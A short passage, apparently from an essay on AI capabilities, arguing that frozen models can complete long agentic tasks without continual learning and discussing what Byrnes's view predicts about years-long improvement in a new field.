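The argument also allows that frozen models can do long tasks. A model starts with a great deal of knowledge and only has to learn enough for the job. It can use what it learned through reinforcement learning before release, along with test results and files that hold far more than its context window. Agents now complete long tasks this way, apparently without any update to their weights during the task.

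Those successes don't show whether the same model could spend years in a new field and keep getting better at it. Byrnes's view makes its clearest prediction about that case, and a test lasting a few days can't settle it. Continual learning looks much less necessary for keeping an agent on a known goal for a few days. The user can write the goal down, so the agent doesn't have to learn it from reward. The agent does have to keep giving the goal weight when the surrounding text suggests doing something else, which people also find difficult, even though their brains learn continually.
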